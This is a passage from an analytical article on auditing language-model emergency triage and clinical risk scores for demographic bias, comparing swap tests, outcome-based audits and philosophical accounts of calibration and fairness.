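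The instruction to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's imbalance from 1.7 to 0.6 with no loss of accuracy, but it barely affected DeepSeek. In GPT-4.1-Nano, it created an imbalance against men about as large as DeepSeek's against women. A hospital that added such an instruction as a precaution could therefore introduce a new bias.

### Name or gender?

Each swap changed both the patient's gender and their name. To find out which mattered, Young and Matthews tested DeepSeek and Gemini with only one changed at a time and compared the answers with those for the original descriptions.

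| What changed | DeepSeek: flip rate | DeepSeek: F/M ratio | Gemini: flip rate | Gemini: F/M ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and name | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |
| Gender and name removed, age kept | 12.9% | 1.25 | 18.0% | 0.95 |

Changing only the gender produced a clear asymmetry against women in DeepSeek's results, equivalent to 2.4 per 100 pairs, compared with 4.4 when the name changed too. The larger asymmetry when both changed suggests that DeepSeek treats "Keisha" differently from "DeShawn". Young and Matthews infer from the ratio of 1.02 in the third row that names had no directional effect, but that test only swapped names of the same gender, so it could not show whether DeepSeek treats women's names differently from men's.

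Changing only the patient's name or only the stated gender flipped more of Gemini's answers than changing both, and neither change alone produced an asymmetry against women. Young and Matthews suggest that Gemini's answers are more stable when the name matches the stated gender, and that its bias arises only from the combination of the two.

A more likely explanation is that Gemini's answers to the original descriptions came from one cloud service and its answers to the altered ones from another. Gemini was consistent within each service, with 0.5% noise on the first and 0.4% on the second, but the two may well have given different answers to the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites research in which a change of serving software alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. Such a difference would explain why three dissimilar alterations all flipped 18% to 19% of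 answers. Young and Matthews mention the change of service as a caveat, but it undermines their conclusion that Gemini and DeepSeek have opposite mechanisms, since DeepSeek's tests all used the same service.

### What blinding leaves in the description

Young and Matthews also infer from DeepSeek's results that age, alone or combined with the symptoms, accounts for the rest of the bias. The model's ratio was 1.25 when they removed name and gender but kept age, and 1.00 when they removed all three.

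The ratio of 1.00 comes from comparing two identical blinded texts, so it would be about 1 for any model, however biased. The ratio of 1.25 comes from comparing a blinded text with the original, which still states the patient's name and gender. Those details could account for the whole asymmetry, even if age had no effect.

For the same reason, the blind condition cannot show whether the remaining text reveals a patient's gender. A list of medications might reveal it, but both blinded versions contain the same list, so any effect cancels out. Zhang studied hints of this kind by adding sentences about 32 facts that should not affect triage, such as a patient's insurance or housing, to 220 patient descriptions. Each fact had a favourable and an unfavourable wording, and for three quarters of the facts, the choice of wording significantly changed the average triage level that GPT-4o-mini assigned.

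One of these facts was arrival by ambulance, which made the model rate patients as more urgent. Among patients the nurses rated as equally urgent, white patients came by ambulance more often than Black patients. A model that never saw a patient's race could therefore still favour white patients.

Blinding also made the models less accurate. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the nurses and 0 means agreement no better than chance, Gemini's score fell only from 0.60 to 0.58, but DeepSeek's fell from 0.54 to 0.45 and Nemotron's from 0.44 to 0.21. Some of this loss was probably avoidable, because the blind condition removed age, which nurses legitimately consider. A hospital could keep age and remove only name and gender. It would still have to compare the model's errors for real women and real men to find out whether the remaining text disadvantaged women.

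## Other audits of emergency triage by language models

Young and Matthews found an asymmetry against women in two models, but they could not establish which triage levels were correct or whether the nurses they used as a standard had the same bias. They also did not test the effect of changing a patient's race. Other researchers have examined each of these questions with different study designs.

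### Black and white versions of the same patient

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested the effect of race by changing a single word. They took 120 cases from the same Boston hospital as EQUITRIAGE and wrote each in five versions. Four versions described the patient as Black, White, Hispanic or Asian (for example, "a 47-year-old Black male"), and the fifth gave no race. The descriptions contained no names, so a name could not affect the result.

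Teams of five copies of one model rated the cases. Developers have proposed such teams in the hope that discussion will average out individual mistakes. Each copy first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing other copies' answers, and a final step combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers tested five models in four arrangements, in which a copy could see all the others, its two neighbours in a ring, the one before it in a chain, or a central copy that saw all the others.

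Each of the 20 combinations was run three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the average triage level was more urgent for the Black versions than for the white versions, and in the other three the averages were equal. The table combines the results from the four arrangements, with about 1,440 pairs for each model.

| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Difference per 100 pairs |
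|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 97 | 25 | 5.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 107 | 47 | 4.2 |
| MedGemma | 92 | 24 | 4.7 |
| Phi-4 | 72 | 25 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0 | 4.9 |

The average difference, 4.4 per 100 pairs, is as large as DeepSeek's imbalance against women in EQUITRIAGE.

All 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so they are not independent tests. Llama's 70 flips could have come from as few as eight patients whom it rated repeatedly. The agreement between five different models is better evidence than the number of runs.

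Wang and colleagues compared the Black version with the white one, not with the version that gave no race, so their results do not show whether the word "Black" raises urgency or the word "White" lowers it. The Hispanic version also got more urgent levels than the white version in 19 of the 20 combinations, and the Asian version did in 18, which fits either explanation.

### The checks that the teams passed

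An audit that compared only accuracy would have found little difference between the Black and white versions of the cases. For 60 of the cases, the researchers compared the teams' triage levels with those in the hospital's records. The average error was between 0.7 and 1.0 levels, and it differed between the two versions by at most 0.044 levels in any combination.

This check is weak because it compares both versions against the same recorded level. Raising a patient's urgency by one level reduces the error if the model had rated the patient too low and increases it otherwise, so the effects partly cancel. All five models rated patients too low more often than too high, and their ratings were slightly more accurate for the Black version in 14 of the 20 combinations.

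A difference of 0.044 levels is also not negligible here, since the racial gaps in urgency were only 0.019 to 0.069 levels. Those gaps are more convincing because they are all in the same direction.

A reader of the teams' discussions would not have noticed the problem either. One case was a man with a history of cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. When he was described as white, all five copies of Qwen3 chose level 3 both before and after discussion. When he was described as Black, three chose level 2 and two chose level 3, as in the white version, but those two switched to level 2 after one round of discussion. Either final decision looks reasonable by itself.

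In a further test, Qwen3 and Mistral had to give reasons. Their final triage levels differed between the Black and white versions in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

Comparing group averages can also miss a difference that arises during discussion. Qwen3's final decisions showed no disparity between men and women. But in the arrangement with a central copy, the gap in imaging recommendations shifted in ten cases during the first round, each time towards men. This evidence is weak because it comes from one model and the researchers selected the ten cases for having shifted.

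Instructing the final step to ignore race, or removing race from its input, changed the racial gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the earlier answers already contained the gap. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Giving every copy the description without race necessarily removed the gap and left accuracy almost unchanged. This remedy is simple when a record states the patient's race, but not when other details reveal it.

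### Whether more urgency is a benefit

A more urgent triage level usually means seeing a doctor sooner, and it protects patients whose condition is worse than it looks. It may also correct an existing disadvantage. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be assigned too low an urgency level.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the extra urgency harmful. It uses up limited staff and beds, and it can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions, which carry their own risks. In a crowded department, moving one patient forward also makes someone else wait longer. Wang and colleagues object most to care that depends on a patient's identity instead of their needs.

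Their objection to unequal treatment does not depend on what happens to the patients, but their claim about consequences needs evidence that the study does not provide. Rating patients as more urgent reduces missed emergencies but increases false alarms. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) calls the trade-off between these errors the central value judgement in triage. To weigh these errors, an auditor has to know which patients were in danger, and comparing two versions of a record does not show that.

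### Using what happened to the patient

For their test, researchers at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas used records from Stanford and from the Boston hospital to pair patients who seemed about equally ill on arrival (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026). They chose the pairs so that only one patient in each later got worse (Alexander, *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, 2026).

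Three open-source models had to choose which patient to prioritise. With neutral clinical information, they did much better than chance at picking the patient who would deteriorate. The researchers then added a detail to that patient's record, such as frequent emergency visits, and asked again. They tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons.

An invented example with 1,000 pairs shows what the outcome adds.

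| | Right patient first, with the detail | Wrong patient first, with the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right patient first, without the detail | 620 | 80 |
| Wrong patient first, without the detail | 30 | 270 |

The model changes its answer in 110 pairs, or 11%. Because the auditor knows which patients deteriorated, they can classify the 80 changes in the top row as harmful and the 30 in the bottom row as helpful. The share of correct choices falls from 70% to 65%. Without outcome data, the auditor could see that the detail usually lowered a patient's priority, but not that those patients needed to go first.

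In the real study, describing a patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful changes in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. These figures do not measure the loss of accuracy, which also depends on how many changes went in the opposite direction.

The design is also limited because the outcome belongs to the real patient, who may never have had the history that the researchers added. Suppose that among patients who look equally ill, 4% of frequent visitors deteriorate and 8% of everyone else does. If only one of a frequent visitor and another patient gets worse, it will be the other patient about two times in three, so a model that ranks the frequent visitor second would usually be right. But in a test that adds a history of frequent visits only to patients who deteriorate, the same rule would be wrong every time. To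 rule out the possibility that the model is following a real difference in risk, an auditor would have to check how often real frequent visitors get worse, which is a question about calibration.

The researchers also compared neutral with stigmatising wording, which keeps the patient and the outcome the same. Stigmatising wording always caused more harmful changes, by 1.4 to 7.1 points according to Alexander. However, some of the effect may come from facts rather than tone, because the examples that UT Southwestern gives differ in both. "17 visits in the past 12 months" is more specific than "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", and a patient who injected heroin today is in a different medical situation from one on maintenance therapy.

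Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift. This is consistent with the finding that models rate Black patients as more urgent. If the word "Black" raises a patient's priority, adding it to the record of the patient who will deteriorate makes the model more likely to choose correctly between two patients. A test for harm to that patient would not flag this as a problem, although adding the same word to the other patient's record could make the model put that patient ahead of the sicker one.

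### A model trained to imitate nurses

EQUITRIAGE and *Disparity Laundering* both measured accuracy against the levels that hospital staff had assigned. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, audited those human decisions themselves. They trained a language model to predict the level a nurse had recorded, then changed the patient's sex to see whether the prediction changed. A model that imitates nurses well should reproduce any difference in how they treat women and men.

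One audit used 144,888 adult visits to Bordeaux University Hospital, half for training and half for testing, and repeated the analysis with records from Boston. A second language model rewrote each description as if the patient were of the opposite sex. Two people, one of them an emergency doctor, checked 750 of the rewrites and found no changes to the clinical facts beyond minor slips.

| | Bordeaux | Boston |
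|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 72,444 | 38,216 |
| Flip rate | 8.4% | 28.2% |
| Flips against women minus flips against men, per 100 pairs | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.9 to 1.3 | 1.7 to 2.7 |
| F/M ratio, calculated from the published rates | 1.3 | 1.2 |

The Bordeaux difference was 1.3 percentage points when the researchers changed the patient's stated sex from male to female and 0.8 points when they changed it from female to male. Adding these to get 2.1 points would count the same comparison twice, so they report a weighted average.

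Several results suggest the model learned the asymmetry from the hospital's records. A smaller model trained only on those records also showed an asymmetry, though a weaker one on one of two measures. The asymmetry appeared mainly when the record listed a female nurse, and was close to zero for male nurses. But male nurses handled only about a fifth of the visits, so the estimates for them are less precise.

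In the Boston data, when Guerra-Adames and colleagues retrained the model without any information about sex, the gap in average predicted urgency between men and women disappeared, and agreement with the nurses rose slightly. This is a reason for caution, because if nurses gave women lower urgency for the same findings, knowing a patient's sex should have helped the model predict their decisions. The effect may be too small to show up in overall agreement, or the model may have exaggerated a pattern in its training data.

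The researchers therefore do not claim to have shown that nurses undertriage women. They calculate that a 1.1% difference would mean about 110,000 less urgent ratings for women in France each year, but warn that this is not a count of harmed patients.

The Bordeaux study shows why agreement with nurses is poor evidence of fairness. Its model agreed with the nurses about as well as human experts agree with each other, but its triage levels still shifted more in one direction when the patient's sex was swapped. If that asymmetry came from the nurses, an audit that treated their levels as correct would mark a model wrong for giving a woman the level she should have had. This would be label bias, like that caused by using cost of care to measure medical need.

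*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* acknowledges part of this problem. It uses nurses' decisions as the correct answers and cites a study in which nurses made errors in 14.7% of cases. The paper compared nurses with physicians on 50 cases and found high agreement, but the two professions could share a bias. Guerra-Adames and colleagues propose a better test, in which clinicians triage the same notes again without knowing the patient's sex.

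### Where the audits disagree

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) was the earliest of these audits to compare many social groups. It tested nine language models on 500 emergency cases written by another model, adding 23 different social descriptions to each case in turn. Combined, the nine models rated Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients as urgent about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than patients with no social description.

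| Audit | Detail changed | Effect on urgency or priority |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Matthews | Gender and name | Lower for women in two of five models, slightly lower for men in one |
| Guerra-Adames and colleagues | Sex | Slightly lower for women |
| Wang and colleagues | Race | Higher for Black than for white patients |
| Omar and colleagues | Race, housing and others | Slightly higher for Black and homeless patients |
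| UT Southwestern | Frequent visits, psychiatric emergencies | Lower |

The two audits that measured the direction of racial bias had matching results, but these differ from the research on human triage that Zhang cites. General-purpose models therefore do not simply copy the biases of emergency staff. However, the evidence from Omar and colleagues is thin, because only two of their nine models showed significant differences in triage, and with 23 groups and nine models, some significant differences would appear by chance.

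Their largest effects were in mental health. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for homeless patients than for patients with no social description. Such a recommendation could help someone who needs care, but the UT Southwestern results suggest that any psychiatric label it leaves in the record could lower the patient's priority on a later visit.

Signs of social disadvantage also shift the ratings in different directions. Homelessness raised urgency while frequent emergency visits lowered it, although many patients have both in their records. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) found a similar contrast in a version of Qwen2.5 trained for triage. Mentioning homelessness made 2.8% of ratings more urgent and 1.4% less urgent, while mentioning several recent visits made 2.0% more urgent and 5.1% less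 urgent.

But stating that the patient had made no visits in six months lowered urgency even more, making 6.3% of ratings less urgent and only 0.3% more urgent. For that model, any mention of past visits, rather than stigma, may have caused the effect. The percentages imply only about 350 cases, so the homelessness result is based on about 15 changed ratings.

The evidence on sex is also mixed. The Bordeaux and Boston imitations disadvantaged women, as did two of EQUITRIAGE's five models, but Qwen3's team decisions showed no sex difference. All the audits in the table except the one by Omar and colleagues drew at least some of their patients from the same Boston hospital, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent samples would be.

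## What the cases share and which disparity counts as unfair

Five of the tools described so far passed some check of calibration or sufficiency but still had a directional bias.

| Tool | What its scores matched | Directional bias | Main cause | Does Chouldechova's theorem explain it? | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | New arrests, about equally well for Black and white defendants | Error-rate gap against Black defendants | Unequal base rates | Partly: it explains why a gap exists but not its size | Better predictors or separate cutoffs |
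| Foryciarz and colleagues' unadjusted heart model | Cardiovascular events, approximately, near the 7.5% threshold | Error-rate gaps between four groups | Unequal base rates and different spreads of risk | Partly: gaps can arise even with equal base rates | More informative predictors |
| Colorectal cancer score without race | Recurrence in all patients together, but not in each group | Error-rate gap, with fewer missed recurrences in white patients | An omitted predictor | No | Adding race, or clinical variables that can replace it |
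| Care-management score | Cost of care | Label bias against Black patients | Cost understates need | No | Predicting illness |
| DeepSeek in EQUITRIAGE | Hospital admissions at each triage level | Swap asymmetry against women | Response to gender and name | No | Removing both details |

Each check compared the tool's output with one recorded outcome, and the bias lay in something the check did not cover. The theorem applies only to the first two tools, where the errors concern the same outcome as the check and the base rates differ.

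A remedy for one cause of a gap between groups can make another problem worse. For example, adding race improved the colorectal score's calibration within groups, but the new score would fail a swap test. An auditor therefore has to know the cause before choosing a remedy. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree on the separate question of whether the gap is unfair.

### Hedden's coins

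Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looks for a predictor that is obviously fair and checks which statistical criteria it fails. If a perfectly fair predictor can fail a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.

In Hedden's example, people receive weighted coins at random and go at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that number as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Room A has 12 people with 75% coins and eight with 12.5% coins. Room B has ten people with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. Hedden assumes the coins land heads in exactly the labeled proportions.

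| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share who get heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 68.8% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31.3% | 48% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 75% | 60% |

The predictor is calibrated in both rooms but fails the other ten criteria that Hedden collected from the literature. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, because the predictor ignores the room, uses only the relevant fact about each person, and predicts as well as anyone could. The gaps between the rooms arise because the coins in room B are closer to even, which makes their flips harder to predict. Chouldechova's theorem does not explain these gaps, since the base rates are equal.

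Hedden's conclusion covers only whether a predictor is unfair to people because of their group, and he allows that failing a criterion may be evidence of such unfairness. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, similarly thinks that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not itself unfair. In the coin example, the FPR is three times the FNR in room A and equal to it in room B, although the predictor treats both kinds of error alike in both rooms.

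Hedden is also cautious about calibration, which he says is "perhaps" necessary. He values it because without it, the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. He adds that fairness may require only sufficiency, because matching the exact percentage is a matter of accuracy.

Hedden also considers unlabelled coins, where every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance. A predictor then has to use the room to be calibrated within groups. Hedden would rather let it use the room than give up calibration. This position supports keeping race in a clinical score when no other variable can replace it.

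Petersen and colleagues also put calibration first. They judge a risk score by how much it reveals about people's risk, and they want both calibration and the area under the curve (AUC) to be similar across groups. They reject the requirement that people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group. If base rates differ, a score that gave everyone's true risk would normally fail that requirement. They do not reject equal error rates for decisions based on a score.

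Their demand for a similar AUC is open to Hedden's objection. In his example the AUC is 0.80 in room A and 0.60 in room B, so a predictor that nobody could improve would count as unfair.

### How people differ from coins

Doctors have to use data about other people to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cancer. The patient lives through those years only once, so doctors can't repeat them to find the risk, the way they could toss a coin many times to find its chance of landing heads.

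In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) argue that this difference matters morally. They compare a car insurer that sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record with one that uses the accidents of similar drivers. The second insurer charges people for what others did, which Viganò and colleagues consider wrong unless something outweighs it. Better predictions might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from errors falls proportionately on different groups. Equal error rates could be one way to meet that condition.

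This reply shows that an example about coins may not settle what fairness requires for people. It does not establish that error rates must be equal, and Viganò and colleagues do not claim it does. The moral objection is also weak in medicine, where most risk scores depend on other patients' data. Viganò and colleagues accept that an emergency doctor should use group statistics if doing so makes a patient more likely to survive.

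Hedden also makes the argument without coins. He takes any calibrated score, such as one for reoffending, and randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms. Error rates may differ between the rooms, but the score does not treat anyone unfairly on the basis of their room. Such a score can use other people's data, so Viganò and colleagues' distinction does not rebut this version.

A better objection is that race, unlike the rooms in Hedden's example, can affect where people live, what care they receive and what their records contain. Hedden acknowledges this but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. He is right, but a gap between real groups may still indicate unfairness far more often than a gap between rooms does.

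### Calibration with crude information

Calibration does not guarantee fairness either, because a score can be calibrated and still hide large differences in risk within a group. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 500 patients with a 5% risk of a disease and 500 with a 35% risk. A blood test can distinguish the low-risk patients from the high-risk ones, but the clinic has test results only for A. It gives everyone in B a score of 20%, the group's base rate. The clinic treats patients with a score of 25% or more, so it treats the 500 high-risk patients in A and nobody in B.

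| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5% or 35% | 20% for everyone |
| Base rate | 20% | 20% |
| Patients treated | 500 | 0 |
| FNR | 12.5% | 100% |
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Net benefit | 0.067 | 0 |

The score is calibrated within both groups, yet 175 patients in B who will fall ill miss a treatment they would have received if they had a test result. A hospital could deliberately produce the same pattern by ignoring what it knew about B.

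The clinic could learn more about B's patients, whereas nobody could learn more about the coins in Hedden's example. An error-rate gap alone does not distinguish the two cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. By this test, the clinic's model would be unfair if B were disadvantaged, but Hedden's predictor would not be.

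In *Informational richness and its impact on algorithmic fairness*, Di Bello and Gong (2023) used a computer simulation to study how the amount of information behind a prediction affects its accuracy and fairness. They conclude that the richness of the information matters a great deal and that equal error rates deserve relatively little weight. They also warn that a model with many variables can fit chance patterns, especially when it is trained on few patients. This may have happened with the more flexible colorectal models, which were poorly calibrated in the smaller groups.

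Passing a calibration check is also weak evidence that developers took care over fairness, because ordinary training often leads to sufficiency on its own. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt prove this in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*.

### The same meaning for whom?

Hedden values calibration because a calibrated score has the same evidential value in every group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and a score calibrated for some of them may be miscalibrated for others. In Hu's example, everyone has a score of 80%, and each combination of race, age and sex has the same number of people. The table gives the share who have the outcome.

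| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined, but not by sex. A white woman aged 20 has a risk of 80% based on her race alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three characteristics. Philosophers call the choice between such groups the reference class problem. Calibration in every possible group would require perfect prediction, because one can always define a group of the people whose outcomes the score predicted wrongly.

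COMPAS is a real example. It roughly satisfied sufficiency for race, but women labeled high-risk reoffended less often than men with the same label.

Hu's argument undermines the claim that calibration by race makes two people's scores mean the same thing, but checking calibration by race can still be useful. A clinic that finds its score understates risk in Black patients can correct that error without deciding which group best describes each patient. Hu allows for such uses, including checking calibration to uncover other kinds of unfairness.

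Another philosopher, Benjamin Eva, would compare only socially important groups and let errors within each group cancel out. Hu describes Eva's example of a risk score for drivers. At a score of 5%, the actual risk is 3.75% for young drivers and 2.5% for old ones, so the score overstates the risk more for the old. At a score of 10%, the error favours the old. Eva considers the score fair to both age groups overall. Hu replies that this does not help the old drivers whom the score treats too harshly.

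The reply is persuasive in medicine. The colorectal cancer score without race overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk ones. Extra tests for the low-risk patients do not help a high-risk patient whose cancer returns unnoticed.

### Can a miscalibrated score be fair?

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that calibration matters for fairness in some uses of a score but not in others. They define unfairness as discrimination, which roughly means treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, in a way that leaves that group's members worse off than others.

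In their first case, Ann and Bob use scores that predict whether they will enjoy a film. Enjoying a film is worth 1, disliking it costs 1, and not watching is worth 0. If the probability of enjoying a film is p, watching it is worth, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

They should therefore watch a film when p is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Bob watches some films he should have skipped and skips some he should have watched. Men end up worse off, which Loi and Heitz count as discrimination.

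Equal error rates would not prevent this. Suppose men and women make the same number of mistakes, but men mistakenly watch films they have a 10% chance of enjoying, while for women the chance is 40%. By the formula, the average loss per mistake is 0.8 for men and 0.2 for women.

In the second case, a judge uses a high-risk or low-risk label to decide who gets parole. Loi and Heitz assume that refusing parole harms only prisoners who would not have reoffended. If the judge refuses parole to the same share of men and women in this group, the average harm to those men and women is equal. Loi and Heitz see no discrimination because neither sex is worse off, even though the label may correspond to different reoffending rates for men and women.

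The film case is convincing, but the parole case shows less than it seems to. The judge's label comes from a calibrated score with different thresholds for men and women, so the case suggests that a label can be fair without equal PPV. It doesn't suggest that a miscalibrated risk score is harmless. Loi and Heitz reply that the label, rather than the score, affects the prisoners. But with different thresholds, a man and a woman with the same risk can get different decisions, which many people would call discrimination.

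*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* reaches a similar conclusion by comparing algorithms with hiring, where people do not usually consider miscalibration unfair bias. The comparison is less persuasive for a clinical score that doctors check against a fixed threshold, because miscalibration then changes who gets treated.

### Shared and competing interests

Ann and Bob both want accurate scores, whereas every prisoner wants a low one. Paulus and Kent base their account of medical fairness on this difference. They consider an unbiased model sufficient for non-polar decisions, where the patient and doctor both want accuracy. But they think even an unbiased model may raise questions of fairness in polar decisions, which ration a benefit or impose a burden.

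The distinction works well for statins, where the problem to fix is miscalibration, such as PREVENT's underprediction of cardiovascular disease in Black adults in their thirties.

COMPAS is clearly polar, since defendants want to go free and the public wants protection. People whom a court detains unnecessarily have a complaint even if the scores are calibrated, so the error-rate gap counts as a harm to weigh. The court should not necessarily equalise the rates, because it might then have to treat defendants with the same risk differently. Paulus and Kent overstate this conflict when they write that a well-calibrated model can never have equal error rates at a single threshold if base rates differ. The blood test score described earlier is a counterexample, since it was calibrated and had equal error rates in groups with base rates of 20% and 50%.

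The care-management score was biased even before it was used to ration places, and Paulus and Kent's remedy is to predict a better outcome. But some people consider rationing places unfair even when the score is accurate, if one group gets too few of them. Petersen and colleagues suggest comparing each group's share of the places with its share of the people who have the outcome. In the first clinic example, group A had 36.4% of all cases and, at a threshold of 20%, also 36.4% of the flags. If a shortage forced the clinic to raise the threshold to 50%, A's share of the flags would fall to 25%, even though the scores would still be perfectly calibrated. This smaller share is not clearly unfair, because giving A more places would mean passing over patients in B with a 50% risk for patients in A with a 20% risk.

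Paulus and Kent's view on using race is harder to defend when treatment is scarce. They would use race in non-polar decisions if it improves predictions, but suggest that using it to ration care is unethical. Yet when Coots and colleagues modelled a shortage of statins, using race raised the net benefit for Black patients by 15%, far more than without a shortage. If the recorded outcomes are accurate, Black patients would lose the most from a ban on using race when treatment is scarce, which is when Paulus and Kent want a ban.

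Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, would judge fairness by the doctor's final decision instead of the score. Their example is an algorithm that estimates pain from knee X-rays. Researchers developed the standard scale in the 1960s with white British patients, and it explains little of the extra pain that Black patients report. The algorithm, trained on a more diverse group, explains much more of it. Grote and Keeling assume that the algorithm is more accurate for Black patients than for white ones, and argue that hospitals may still use it if doctors' final decisions are fair. Their argument relies on doctors to correct the algorithm's errors, but with the care-management score, doctors corrected at most a small part of the bias.

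In a crowded emergency department, triage is polar because seeing one patient sooner makes others wait. Paulus and Kent say the most rigorous idea of fairness is that similar patients should not be treated differently because of race or sex. But they point out that ordinary patient data cannot establish what caused a difference in treatment without assumptions that nobody can check. A swap test avoids much of this difficulty because the auditor changes the recorded race or sex directly, though it measures only the effect of the words in the record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers also object that sex and race are partly made up of other facts about a person's life, so removing the label does not remove the characteristic.

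DeepSeek's asymmetry against women would be easiest to defend if women really were at lower risk than men with the same recorded symptoms. Without evidence of this, we have good reason to treat the asymmetry as unfair, since it can make a woman wait longer because her record lists her as female.

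## How to audit a clinical risk score for both properties

No single test covers both calibration within groups and directional bias, so an auditor has to combine several. The audit starts with the outcome record, because a faulty record spoils every later comparison that relies on it.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and who gains from a flag | A comparison that measures the wrong harm | Uses of the score that nobody planned |
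| 2. Test the recorded outcome against a closer measure of need | Label bias | Need that neither measure records |
| 3. Measure signed calibration error in each group | Scores that overstate or understate a group's risk | Label bias, and errors that cancel out within a group |
| 4. Compare false positive rate (FPR), false negative rate (FNR) and positive predictive value (PPV) at the threshold in use | Error-rate gaps | The cause of a gap |
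| 5. Swap demographic details, if the tool reads text | Swap asymmetry | Which of the two answers was right |
| 6. Work out what caused each gap | Gaps that come from the mix of patients | Causes the auditor did not think to test |
| 7. Choose a remedy and repeat the audit | Side effects of the remedy | Later changes in patients or care |

### The decision and the outcome record

Before calculating anything, the auditor should write down the threshold, the groups to compare and the smallest gap that would matter. Roy and colleagues also describe each use of a score by who reads it, when they read it, what they do next and what harm each kind of error causes. These details can change which measure comes first. For a score that predicts death in hospital, they put calibration ahead of error rates because doctors and families discuss the predicted risk. If the hospital later uses the same score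 for another decision, the auditor has to start again.

The auditor next finds a measure closer to patients' real need than the outcome the score predicts, and compares it across groups among patients with the same score. If the score predicts cost, the closer measure might be laboratory results. If it predicts diagnoses, the auditor could test a random sample of people, including some whom no doctor has examined. Where no better measure exists, clinicians can review a sample of records with the patients' race and sex hidden.

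Hospital admission needs this check. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used 160,016 adult emergency visits in Boston to build models that predict admission. Doctors admitted the patient in 39% of visits by white patients and 14% of visits by Black patients. Age, illness and doctors' habits could all contribute to this difference, and a model that reproduced the effects of all three would pass a calibration check against admissions. An auditor could look at the patients whom doctors sent home and compare how many in each group came back seriously ill within a few days. This comparison would miss patients who went to another hospital.

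Missing outcomes cause a related problem. Suppose a clinic has follow-up data only for patients who came back, and ill patients come back more often than healthy ones. The data then overstate everyone's risk. If this difference in return rates is larger in one group, a score can look calibrated in both groups' records even though the same score corresponds to different real risks in each group.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out how the selection of patients into the data affects calibration in the full population, for a model that uses each patient's group and fits the available data perfectly. If a patient's chance of being in the data depends only on their group, or only on the model's other variables, the score stays calibrated. If it depends only on the outcome, the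 score keeps sufficiency but loses calibration. If it depends on the outcome and the group together, the score can lose both. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases using the data alone and has to find out how patients came to be included.

### Calibration when the score changes treatment

For patients near the decision threshold, the auditor should calculate in each group

signed calibration error = average score − outcome rate.

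Negative values again mean that the score understates the group's risk. Many audits instead report expected calibration error, which ignores direction and can hide a large error in one band of scores. Roy and colleagues tested their audit method, KAISEN, on invented patients, for whom they knew the source of every disparity. The data covered 16 diseases and 15 characteristics such as race, income and insurance. Expected calibration error averaged 0.069 across the groups, but the error in each group's worst band averaged 0.341. Part of that difference is probably noise, since half the groups had about 300 patients or fewer spread over ten bands. Using a band around the threshold, chosen in advance, avoids both problems.

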